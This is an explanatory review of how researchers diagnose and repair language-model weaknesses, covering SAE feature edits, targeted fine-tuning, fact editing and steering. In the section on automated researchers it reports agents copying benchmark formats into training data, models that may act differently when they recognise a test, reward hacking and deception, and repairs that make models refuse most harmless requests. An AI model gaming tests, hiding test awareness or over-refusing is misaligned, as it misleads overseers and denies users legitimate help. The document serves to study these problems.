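Suppose a wrong answer has a margin of −2, and ten features each lower the margin by 0.3. Ablating any one of them raises the margin to −1.7, which leaves the answer wrong, but ablating all ten raises it to +1 and corrects the answer. Testing the features one at a time would show ten small effects and no corrections, much as Nourbakhsh and colleagues found. If the rest of the model compensates for a missing feature, each effect would look even smaller.

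The unstable signs count against this simple version. If the ten features always lowered the margin, ablating one would help in every template and every order of the options. A distributed mechanism would therefore have to work differently from one prompt to the next, which is hard to distinguish from an effect of context. Nourbakhsh and colleagues say their findings are consistent with higher-level behaviour remaining spread over many features.

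Researchers have traced the distributed mechanism behind number comparison in more detail. According to *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the model represents the size of each number along a separate direction and copies the first number to the position of the second. Some MLP neurons then compare the numbers only within particular ranges, and later neurons combine these local results into a general comparison. Ablating one of the local neurons should therefore affect some pairs of numbers but not others. But the later neurons write the result to a single direction, which affects the model's output. So a single edit in one place may control the result even when many parts share the computation.

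An SAE may not have a feature for that place. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests how well each method locates a quantity that a model is supposed to compute, such as the carried digit in an addition. Its tasks include multiple-choice questions. Distributed alignment search, which fits a direction to labelled examples, did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. A failure to find a controlling SAE feature in Gemma could therefore mean either that the SAE divides the computation in an unhelpful way or that no such place exists. *MIB* allows for the second possibility in its addition task, where the models may not have a carrying step.

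No experiment in the paper shows that the selected features *represent* "answer competition", a contest between options. Editing these features moves the right answer relative to the strongest wrong one, but so does editing random features, at 0.146 on average. And if a model answers wrongly because the signal for a wrong option is stronger than the signal for the right one, the competition is at least part of the mechanism of the error, so the two descriptions aren't really alternatives.

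On the five claims, the study shows that the models often answer wrongly across many formats, that features predict errors on new questions, though random features do almost as well, and that edits on the answer options have a small effect beyond that of the controls. It didn't test whether the unmodified models fail through these features, and the edits don't amount to a repair. The results come from two small models, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues warn that larger ones may behave differently.

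The 1.47 million prompts could be used for a stronger test. The model will answer some questions correctly with the options in one order and incorrectly in another. An experimenter could look for features that differ between the two runs and patch them as a group from the correct run into the failing one, with groups of random features as controls. The two runs have different correct letters, so the patch would have to carry over the preferred option without its letter. If groups of features corrected answers that single features couldn't, that would be evidence for a distributed mechanism.

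## Repairing a weakness without knowing its mechanism

In the Gemma experiments, more than 43,000 edits to selected features corrected 37 wrong answers. A developer who only wants right answers could skip the search for a feature and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of suitable examples.

There is a strong case for repairing a weakness without knowing its mechanism. Training adjusts many weights at once to make the right answers more probable, so it can change a computation spread over hundreds of features without anyone having to find them. Developers can also directly test the result they care about, whether the model gets new questions right. If it does, and nothing else has got worse, they may not need to know the internal cause. Finding a mechanism also doesn't guarantee a repair, as the counting experiments showed.

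### Comparing with an equal amount of other data

The developer first describes the weakness, collects or generates training examples that match the description, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. A second copy gets the same number of examples, chosen at random or by another method. Both copies then answer new questions. In an invented case, the results might be:

| | Date questions | Other questions |
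|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% |
| After 1,000 random examples | 58% | 84% |
| After 1,000 date examples | 66% | 83% |

Training on the date examples raised the score on date questions by 16 percentage points, but training on random examples raised it by 8. Any extra training might help a model, for example by teaching it to finish its answers in the expected form. Only the 8-point difference is evidence that the choice of examples mattered.

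Zeng and colleagues ran such a comparison with the weaknesses EvalTree found. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and a DeepSeek coding model on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Another language model wrote all the training questions and answers. Its prompt named a weakness drawn at random from EvalTree's list for the targeted data, and described the benchmark's general subject for the control data. With equal amounts of data and five random seeds, the targeted data raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as the control data did. It also did better than data aimed at weaknesses found by two other methods. This is good evidence that the description of the weakness matters, although we can't tell from accuracy on the whole test set whether the gain came on the weak topics.

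*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) presents STAT, a method that chooses training data based on where a model's written solutions go wrong. A reward model scores each step of the model's solutions to 1,000 MATH questions and flags the poor solutions. GPT-4o mini then names the skills missing from each flagged solution. For instance, one model set up a problem about an ellipse correctly but failed to solve the resulting equation, so it needed practice with equations rather than ellipses. STAT then either selects existing training questions that need the missing skills or has GPT-4o mini write new ones.

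The table shows accuracy on 4,000 other MATH questions. Two of the controls use questions similar to those that were difficult for the model. In the example, these would be more ellipse questions.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Original MATH training set | 7,500 | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| The same questions with rewritten solutions added | 9,500 | 45.2% | 56.6% |
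| Only the hardest levels | 9,500 | 45.6% | 56.7% |
| Selected by similarity | 9,500 | 46.0% | 57.5% |
| Newly written, by similarity | 9,500 | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| Selected by missing skill | 9,500 | 51.5% | 58.4% |
| Newly written, by missing skill | 9,500 | 50.2% | 59.4% |

The headline gain of 7.5 points is the difference between 51.5% and the untrained Llama model's score. Compared with the matching control, selecting questions by skill added 5.5 points for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen, and writing new questions by skill added 1.4 for Llama and 3.0 for Qwen. A score on 4,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the gains of 0.9 and 1.4 could be noise. The two larger gains are probably real, though results also vary between training runs.

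STAT's advantage on MATH shrank after a further round of reinforcement learning, which favours the model's correct answers to practice problems. Llama's gap fell from 5.5 points to 1.8. Qwen reached 61.6% with reinforcement learning alone and 61.8% or 62.8% with STAT first.

Llama's average score over nine tests rose by up to 6.7 points, but about a third of that gain came from solving six more problems across two editions of AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems a year. The model had 64 attempts at each problem.

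Before-and-after scores are hard to interpret without a control. In *AutoDetect*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six models on about 1,000 questions that their agents had found difficult for those models, with reference answers by GPT-4. Mistral 7B's score on the GSM8K mathematics questions rose from 42.9% to 54.8%, while Llama 3 70B's rose only from 92.2% to 92.4%. The gains could come from targeting the models' weaknesses or from imitating GPT-4. One comparison suggests that targeting helped, because Llama 2 7B improved more with questions chosen for its own weaknesses than with questions chosen for those of GPT-3.5. Cheng and colleagues also report better results than with Self-Instruct, which generates training data without targeting.

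### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave the whole repair task to AI agents. They chose ten unwanted behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, invented claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each behaviour, they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed it. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and receive the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, without seeing any test questions. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

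For each benchmark $b$, they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents' target was the geometric mean of this fraction over the benchmarks, which is zero if the score on even one benchmark doesn't improve.

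The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. In most cases, a large part of the gap remained. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The agents' methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures they worked on, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

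Most of the 1,601 proposed methods used ordinary training. Supervised fine-tuning was the main method in 56%. Preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, was the main method in 28%. Another 14% used self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions of a copy of itself. Nearly three quarters took training answers from the target model's own output.

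The best method for deception started from an idea about the cause. Gemma 2 2B can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may answer Sydney if a document says so. The agent reasoned that the model had stored the correct fact and that misleading text changed its output. It therefore trained the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. These are minimal pairs, used for training instead of testing. The agent also left the MLPs unchanged, citing earlier research that located factual recall there.

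About 24% of all proposals worked directly on the model's internals by steering or editing activations. For jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to a direction linked to refusal. The winning method for sycophancy pushed the activations of a copy of the model away from a "sycophantic" direction, then trained the model to imitate that copy. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions to see what each ingredient contributed. Supervised fine-tuning with any permitted data closed 4.5% of the gap, adding self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, and allowing everything, including steering, raised it to 26.4%. Steering therefore seems to have helped, though each figure comes from a single search. The agents judged steering by benchmark scores, which can't show that the unmodified model becomes sycophantic through that direction.

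In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 could change an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 only by writing training data for it. With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap across ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The comparison probably favours the model trained on Sonnet's data, because the same kind of automated audit guided the search and produced the final scores. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports that an earlier agent also reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias by fine-tuning, and did better than baselines that didn't adapt to the model.

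### The cause that a training experiment tests

Training two copies of a model on different data is an intervention on the data. If the copy trained on targeted data does better, the choice of data caused the difference, at least for that model and training procedure. This doesn't show that a shortage of such data caused the original weakness, because targeted data can make up for a weakness that has another cause.

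The result also doesn't identify an internal feature. If training on date questions corrects the model's answers, it may have weakened the suspected date feature, or left that feature unchanged and strengthened another computation that now outweighs it. He et al. leave open whether the missing skills correspond to particular circuits in the model.

If an experiment changes both the training method and the data, its result supports only a claim about the combination. In the restricted searches on sycophancy, agents that could change the data without limit achieved little until they could also change what the training rewarded.

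### When a repair only looks successful

A model can learn the style of a test. In one search for a defence against prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a text it is processing, the agents saw scores from only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on one they had not seen, but on two other unseen benchmarks it closed only 2.0% of the gap and widened it by 11.9%. In three similar searches on jailbreaks, the winning methods' average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero. Agents may even teach a test's style deliberately. The researchers caught ten attempts to write training data that copied a benchmark's format, though none of these reached the top three.

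Even several benchmarks can overstate how well a repair worked. Chen and colleagues also tested the repaired models with Petri, a tool in which one model invents difficult conversations and grades the worst behaviour in each from 1 (safe) to 10. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the possible improvement, similar to the 79% on the benchmarks. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28%, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

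A repair may also suppress the symptom by making the model less useful. The simplest way to stop a model from complying with harmful requests is to make it refuse nearly everything. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. Some of the trained models complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

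General improvement can look targeted when researchers measure it on questions the model used to fail. On MATH questions that were difficult for Llama 3.2 3B, training on STAT's newly written data raised accuracy from 18.2% to 31.7%. But training on the original MATH set also raised it to 22.9%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The model will have failed some of the selected questions by chance, so almost any retraining will seem to help. Training on newly written but untargeted control data raised accuracy to 27.3%, which leaves 4.4 of the 13.5 points gained attributable to targeting.

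Finally, an apparent weakness may be a fault in the test. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of prompts about ethical communication in sensitive contexts. Many of these prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied. Training GPT-4 to win those votes would have made it worse by teaching it to comply with such requests.

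### When to look for the mechanism

Fine-tuning is a sensible first attempt if examples are plentiful, the failure is common and some side effects are acceptable. Knowing the mechanism becomes more valuable when one of these conditions is not met.

Suitable data may be scarce, for instance if only a few specialists can write correct answers. The agents' methods typically used about 300 examples for social bias and 2,800 for invented claims. For a given failure, methods that used more examples usually didn't score better, but a developer with only 20 has few to train on and even fewer left for testing. Understanding the cause could help the developer choose which examples to write.

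Rare failures are difficult to train away and even harder to test for. If a model fails once in 10,000 prompts, a test with 10,000 new prompts will show no failures about 37% of the time even if the repair did nothing. The ten-failure study avoided this problem by using only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9. If an internal feature causes the failure and is active more often than the failure occurs, the developer could measure that feature instead.

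Some repairs must fix a weakness without changing the model's other abilities. The agents' methods had to pass checks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, but these checks could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction following got worse in all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was statistically clear, but drops in all ten are unlikely to be due to chance. Editing one component may do less damage if that component has few other functions.

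The strongest reason to examine a model's internals is that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In their searches on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model show more signs of knowing it was being tested. Their judge had access only to what the model wrote, so a model that recognised the test without mentioning it would have passed. More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem, but an experimenter could look for a feature that distinguishes tests from ordinary use and ablate it in the repaired model. If the failure returned, and ablating comparable features didn't bring it back, that would be evidence that the repair depended on the model recognising the test.

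## Repairing a located mechanism and judging the result

Tracing a failure to one part of a model is a poor guide to where to repair it, at least when the failure concerns a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that knowing where a model stores a fact hardly helps to predict where an edit to that fact will succeed.

### Locating a fact and overwriting it

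Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. To locate each fact they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model is completing a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in, and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability recovers:

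$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, restored activations}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

A large effect means that those activations carry information about the answer.

To edit a fact, they mainly used ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. For instance, an edit might make GPT-J place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

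$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If the probability of "Sweden" rises from 0.02 to 0.951, the score is 0.95.

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, which was chosen because tracing effects there were large on average. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts with the largest tracing effects at that layer. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts seemed to be at layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layers 4–9 changed them successfully. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

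ROME's high success rate exaggerates this contrast. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and other methods, including fine-tuning one layer or five. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

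Both results can hold because causal tracing shows where information passes through the model in an ordinary run, while editing shows where a change can override that information. Hase and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation but didn't test it. For example, if layer 18 adds 4 to the logit of "Spain" and an edit at layer 6 adds 10 to the logit of "Sweden", the model now answers "Sweden" even though layer 18 still does what it did before. In a real model, the later layers would also react to the edit.

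If a date feature makes a wrong answer more likely, the developer can remove that effect or add a stronger opposing one. An edit that adds an opposing effect may work on the test questions but fail on others where the date feature has a stronger effect.

The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two older models. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research concerns facts because a fact has a clear subject and target answer. Whether skills and habits follow the same pattern is still an open question.

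### When any location will do

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) later found something similar for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier team had trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, then made the model's answers more truthful by steering the 16 heads with the best probes. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the result with steering 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering the located heads worked far better, with a p-value of about $10^{-8}$.

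This looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads, since it includes a random control. But the comparison was unfair. The steering direction for each head came from the same activations as its probe, so heads with poor probes also got poor directions. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location, by training on pairs of true and false answers:

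$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\,W b$$

Here $r$ is the layer's normal output, $o$ is the output of its attention heads before the matrix $W$ combines them, $b$ is the direction to add, and $a$ determines how strongly to add it on each input. Training adjusts $a$ and $b$, and setting $b$ to zero outside the chosen heads confines the edit to those heads.

Applying these edits to the 16 located heads worked about as well as applying the same training to every head, but editing the random sets often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them also matched the full training, though none of those five had an accurate probe.

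Most single heads did not reach that level, so location matters to some extent. The located heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, and the experiment covers only one model and one behaviour. Still, it shows that a successful repair is weak evidence for the diagnosis behind it, because with enough optimization an edit can work in a place that had little to do with the original failure.

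Locating individual neurons may be more useful than choosing a layer. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) does this and reports better results on a set of factual edits than other methods that locate a fact before editing it. That comparison alone doesn't show how much localization helped, because the methods also differ in how they edit.

Localization guides repairs most reliably when designers build the location into the model. Lee and colleagues cite "concept bottleneck" models, which first predict named concepts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then base their answer on those concepts. If a doctor corrects a wrong concept, the model updates its answer. Such corrections improved predictions about the X-rays, but the method requires experts to label concepts for training and to correct the model's mistakes. Ordinary language models have no such layer of named concepts.

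### Removing what the training data can't rule out

Internal analysis has also guided some repairs in ordinary models. It is most useful when the available data can't distinguish the behaviour a developer wants from the one they don't want.

A classifier trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses can score perfectly by recognising gender, and more training on the same data will not correct this. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for such cases. The researcher finds the SAE features that most affect the classifier's decisions. A person then examines what these features respond to and ablates those that are irrelevant to the task. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of irrelevant features.

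Marks and colleagues report that the classifier generalised better after the ablation. The researchers need biographies of female professors or male nurses only to test whether the method worked. However, someone must be able to tell which features are irrelevant. This is fairly easy for pronouns when the task is to judge someone's profession, but harder for a failure whose cause nobody has guessed. The evidence about this kind of edit is also mixed. Spurious Correlation Removal, an SAEBench evaluation that scores SAEs on much the same task, gave unreliable results in Chanin's audit.

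Concept ablation fine-tuning applies the idea during training. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, first look for directions that represent concepts they don't want the model to rely on. While they fine-tune the model, they remove each such direction $d$, of length 1, from the activations:

$$x' = x - d\,(d \cdot x)$$

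During training, the model can't reduce its errors by relying more on the concept, so it has to learn the task another way. The direction is removed only during training, and the model runs normally afterwards. The method was tested on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave harmfully on other subjects. It reduced harmful answers about tenfold without changing the training data or worsening performance on the training task.

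### Features that control emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers looked for the features behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. One feature pushed the original model towards misalignment more effectively than any other they tried. In the model's pretraining data, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and among jailbreak prompts, on those that try to give the assistant a different character. The researchers therefore called it a "toxic persona" feature.

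In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Training on bad examples strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering misaligned models the other way brought their rate of misaligned answers nearly back to its original level.

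This is better evidence than a one-way edit because the same features change when the failure develops, can produce it in a model that lacks it, and can suppress it in a model that has it. The result is also much stronger than that of the edits to Gemma 3, which corrected few answers. One reason may be that the misaligned models could still produce the good behaviour they had recently moved away from, whereas a model that fails a medical question may never have learned the answer.

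Even here, a developer could repair the model without knowing about the feature. OpenAI's researchers report that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment. The feature may be more useful as a warning sign, since a developer could check after each round of training whether it has become stronger.

### A repair for a company's own problem

Sieve is a rare case in which SAE features helped with a problem a company already had. Benchify used a language model to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find errors. The company wanted these tests to avoid regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but the model kept using them.

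The model card for Tilde Research's *sieve_coding* describes SAEs for three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on a billion tokens of Python code and instructions. Training took around nine hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, so the cost was small. Tilde's researchers used features that detect regular expressions to steer the model away from writing them. (Lee and colleagues describe Sieve as promoting these features to help with tasks that needed regular expressions, which is the opposite of what Benchify wanted.)

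Marks reports in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that, before Sieve, Benchify had tried better prompts and had asked a second model to rewrite the answers. The prompt contained so many instructions that when one change stopped the model from using regular expressions, the model broke other rules. Tilde's researchers also trained probes on examples they had collected and steered with the probes' directions, but Sieve's SAE features worked better.

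Marks found this surprising. He thought collecting good examples of regular expressions should be tedious but possible, and he put the chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their probe data at about 30%. He also wanted someone else to confirm that a simple change to the prompt wouldn't solve the problem. He guessed that more capable models will follow long instructions well enough to make this repair unnecessary.

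There was also a simpler baseline. In the discussion of Marks's post, another researcher asked why Benchify couldn't detect regular expressions in the output and generate those parts again. If 10% of answers contain one, this takes only 1.11 attempts per accepted answer on average. With 20 such rules, each broken independently in 10% of answers, it would take about 8 attempts:

$$\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 1.11, \qquad \frac{1}{0.9^{20}} \approx 8.2$$

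So an internal edit looks more worthwhile when there are many rules, or when a program can't easily detect that the model has broken one.

### Prompting is hard to beat

Sieve's advantage over prompting is unusual. *AxBench* (2025) compares steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method must make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

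Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. At one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, prompting scored 1.07 and SAE features scored 0.14. Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.16, so SAE features did no better than a method that doesn't need an SAE.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call their study, *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of the original comparison, which they argue was unfair to SAEs. They report that SAEs perform nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, when researchers select and label the features with supervision. This agrees with Arad and colleagues' finding that many features are unsuitable for steering. But supervision requires labelled examples, which a developer could also use for fine-tuning.

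Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another comparison, this one on making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Directions calculated from the activations scored 84.5, while those calculated from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. For controlling outputs, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend trying directions calculated from the activations before putting resources into an SAE.

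These tests are only partly relevant to repairing a weakness. AxBench tests behaviors that can be requested in a sentence, which is the ideal case for a prompt. A model can follow the instruction "mention this concept", but "answer questions about dates correctly" gives it no new information to use. A prompt can still help if it gives the model a procedure, such as writing out the items of a list before counting them. A developer should therefore try this kind of prompt before editing a feature.

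### Where to make the change

A developer can edit activations, edit weights or train the model further. These options differ in which inputs they affect, how long they last and what else they may damage.

| | Reach | Permanence | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing activations | Any text processed while the edit is on, or only texts where the feature is active | Lasts until someone switches it off, but needs control of the running model | Harm to other abilities that use the same direction |
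| Editing weights | Every input that depends on the changed weights | Stays in every copy of the model, though later training may undo it | Wrong changes to related facts or similar inputs |
| Retraining | Potentially any computation in the model | The same as for edited weights | Broad changes that are hard to predict |

Activation edits are the easiest to reverse, so they suit a first test, but they can still do a lot of damage. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening refusal features made a model better at resisting jailbreaks, both in single messages and over longer conversations, but lowered its scores on several unrelated benchmarks, even when the inputs were safe.

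Adding a controller that turns the edit on or off for each input can limit such damage, but the repair then depends on the controller too. If the controller misses an input that needs the edit, the failure returns, and if it applies the edit to the wrong input, it may spoil a good answer. Changing the weights avoids this dependence and also works for people who download the model and run it without the developer's software.

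The first two options overlap. Adding the same direction to the activations on every token is equivalent to adding a constant to a layer's output, and a developer can store that constant with the weights. Wang and Veitch's formula also describes both a change to $W$ and an edit whose strength depends on the input. An SAE feature is harder to convert into a weight change because its strength stays at zero below a threshold, and changing a single matrix can't reproduce that threshold.

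Retraining suits causes spread over many parts of the model, but its side effects can be just as widespread, as they were with the automated researchers' repairs. Concept ablation fine-tuning is a compromise that changes the model through training but uses internal analysis to restrict what the model can learn.

### Counting corrections and new errors

Suppose a developer acts on the date diagnosis by halving the feature's strength wherever it is active. The developer sets the size of the edit on one set of questions and tests it on 1,000 new ones. The unedited model gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The repair corrects 40 of the 200 failures and breaks 24 of the 800 successes, so the net gain is

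$$\frac{40 - 24}{1000} = 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

and accuracy rises from 80% to 81.6%. A report that mentioned only the corrections would describe a repair that fixes 20% of failures. That's true, but it leaves out more than half as many new errors.

The gain could also be luck. The repair changed the result on 64 questions, and if it were equally likely to help or harm, it would correct at least 40 of them about 3% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from roughly 0 to 3.2 points. If the model's answers are sampled randomly, the developer should also run the unedited model twice, since some answers will change between runs without any repair.

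Whether the repair helps in practice depends on how often the model fails. It corrects 20% of wrong answers and breaks 3% of right ones. If $f$ is the share of questions the model gets wrong, the repair breaks even when

$$0.20\,f = 0.03\,(1 - f), \qquad f \approx 13\%$$

On easier questions, where the model fails only 5% of the time, the repair would correct about 10 answers in 1,000 and break about 28. This assumes both rates stay the same, which the developer would have to check. A repair that looks good on a benchmark full of difficult questions can therefore make a product worse.

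The repair also has to compete with simpler changes. The results on the same 1,000 questions might be:

| Change | Corrected | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the date feature | 40 | 24 | 1.6 points |
| Same edit to random active features | 22 | 20 | 0.2 points |
| Ask the model to list the dates in order first | 66 | 16 | 5.0 points |

The comparison with random features supports the diagnosis, but the comparison with the prompt counts against the repair. A fair test also gives every method the same information. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a repair for errors caused by distracting documents, which adjusts the activations until the model produces a known correct answer. This shows that the model can still reach that answer, but the method requires knowing the answer in advance.

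### Rewording, related questions and other abilities

The new questions should include some with different wording. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, one study that used SAE features to find sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B reported a gain of 37.2 points on a standard test with one prompt template, but only 3.0 points with another. A developer who tried only the first template would have greatly overestimated the gain with the second.

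Research on editing facts offers tests for judging a repair. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) measures whether an edit works on the original prompt, carries over to paraphrases, and leaves answers to unrelated prompts unchanged. *Precise Localization of Memories* adds "portability", which includes whether the model applies the new fact when a question uses another name for the subject or requires the fact as a reasoning step. To test portability for dates, the developer could ask a question in which working out a date is only the first step.

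Side effects are most likely on inputs that resemble the target. Hase and colleagues check whether an edit to a fact about Paris also changes what the model says about Marseille. A repair to how a model handles dates should therefore be tested on clock times, fractions and software version numbers, as well as on general knowledge and instruction following. It helps to decide in advance how large a drop in scores is acceptable, and to use enough questions to detect a drop of that size.

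A repair that does nothing will pass every test for side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* therefore treats a good score for leaving other answers unchanged as invalid if the edit rarely succeeded.

### Whether the repair lasts

Developers often continue to train a model after repairing it, and this can undo the repair. The work on emergent misalignment shows that a small amount of narrow training can strongly change the features that control a model's behaviour. To test for this, a developer can train the repaired model and the original on the same ordinary data, then test both on the date questions again. The repair didn't last if the gap between their scores closes because the repaired model got worse, rather than because the original improved.

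Later repairs can also interfere with earlier ones. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* measures success after a series of edits, so a fact that changed correctly at first can count as a failure if a later edit disturbs it. An activation edit is also vulnerable to further training, which may change what the feature's direction represents. The software will keep halving the old feature even if it no longer relates to dates.

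Training a repaired model on ordinary data isn't a hard enough test if someone has a reason to bring the old behaviour back. This applies particularly to unlearning, in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask that comparisons of unlearning methods include deliberate attempts to teach the model that knowledge again.

They rate an improvement over a baseline, together with a check of other abilities, as moderate evidence that a feature is useful for controlling a task. For stronger evidence, they want matched baselines and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence. The date repair hasn't reached that level, and its developer has little reason to pursue it while a one-line prompt gains three times as much. If the prompt passes the same tests, it is the better repair, even if the diagnosis is correct.
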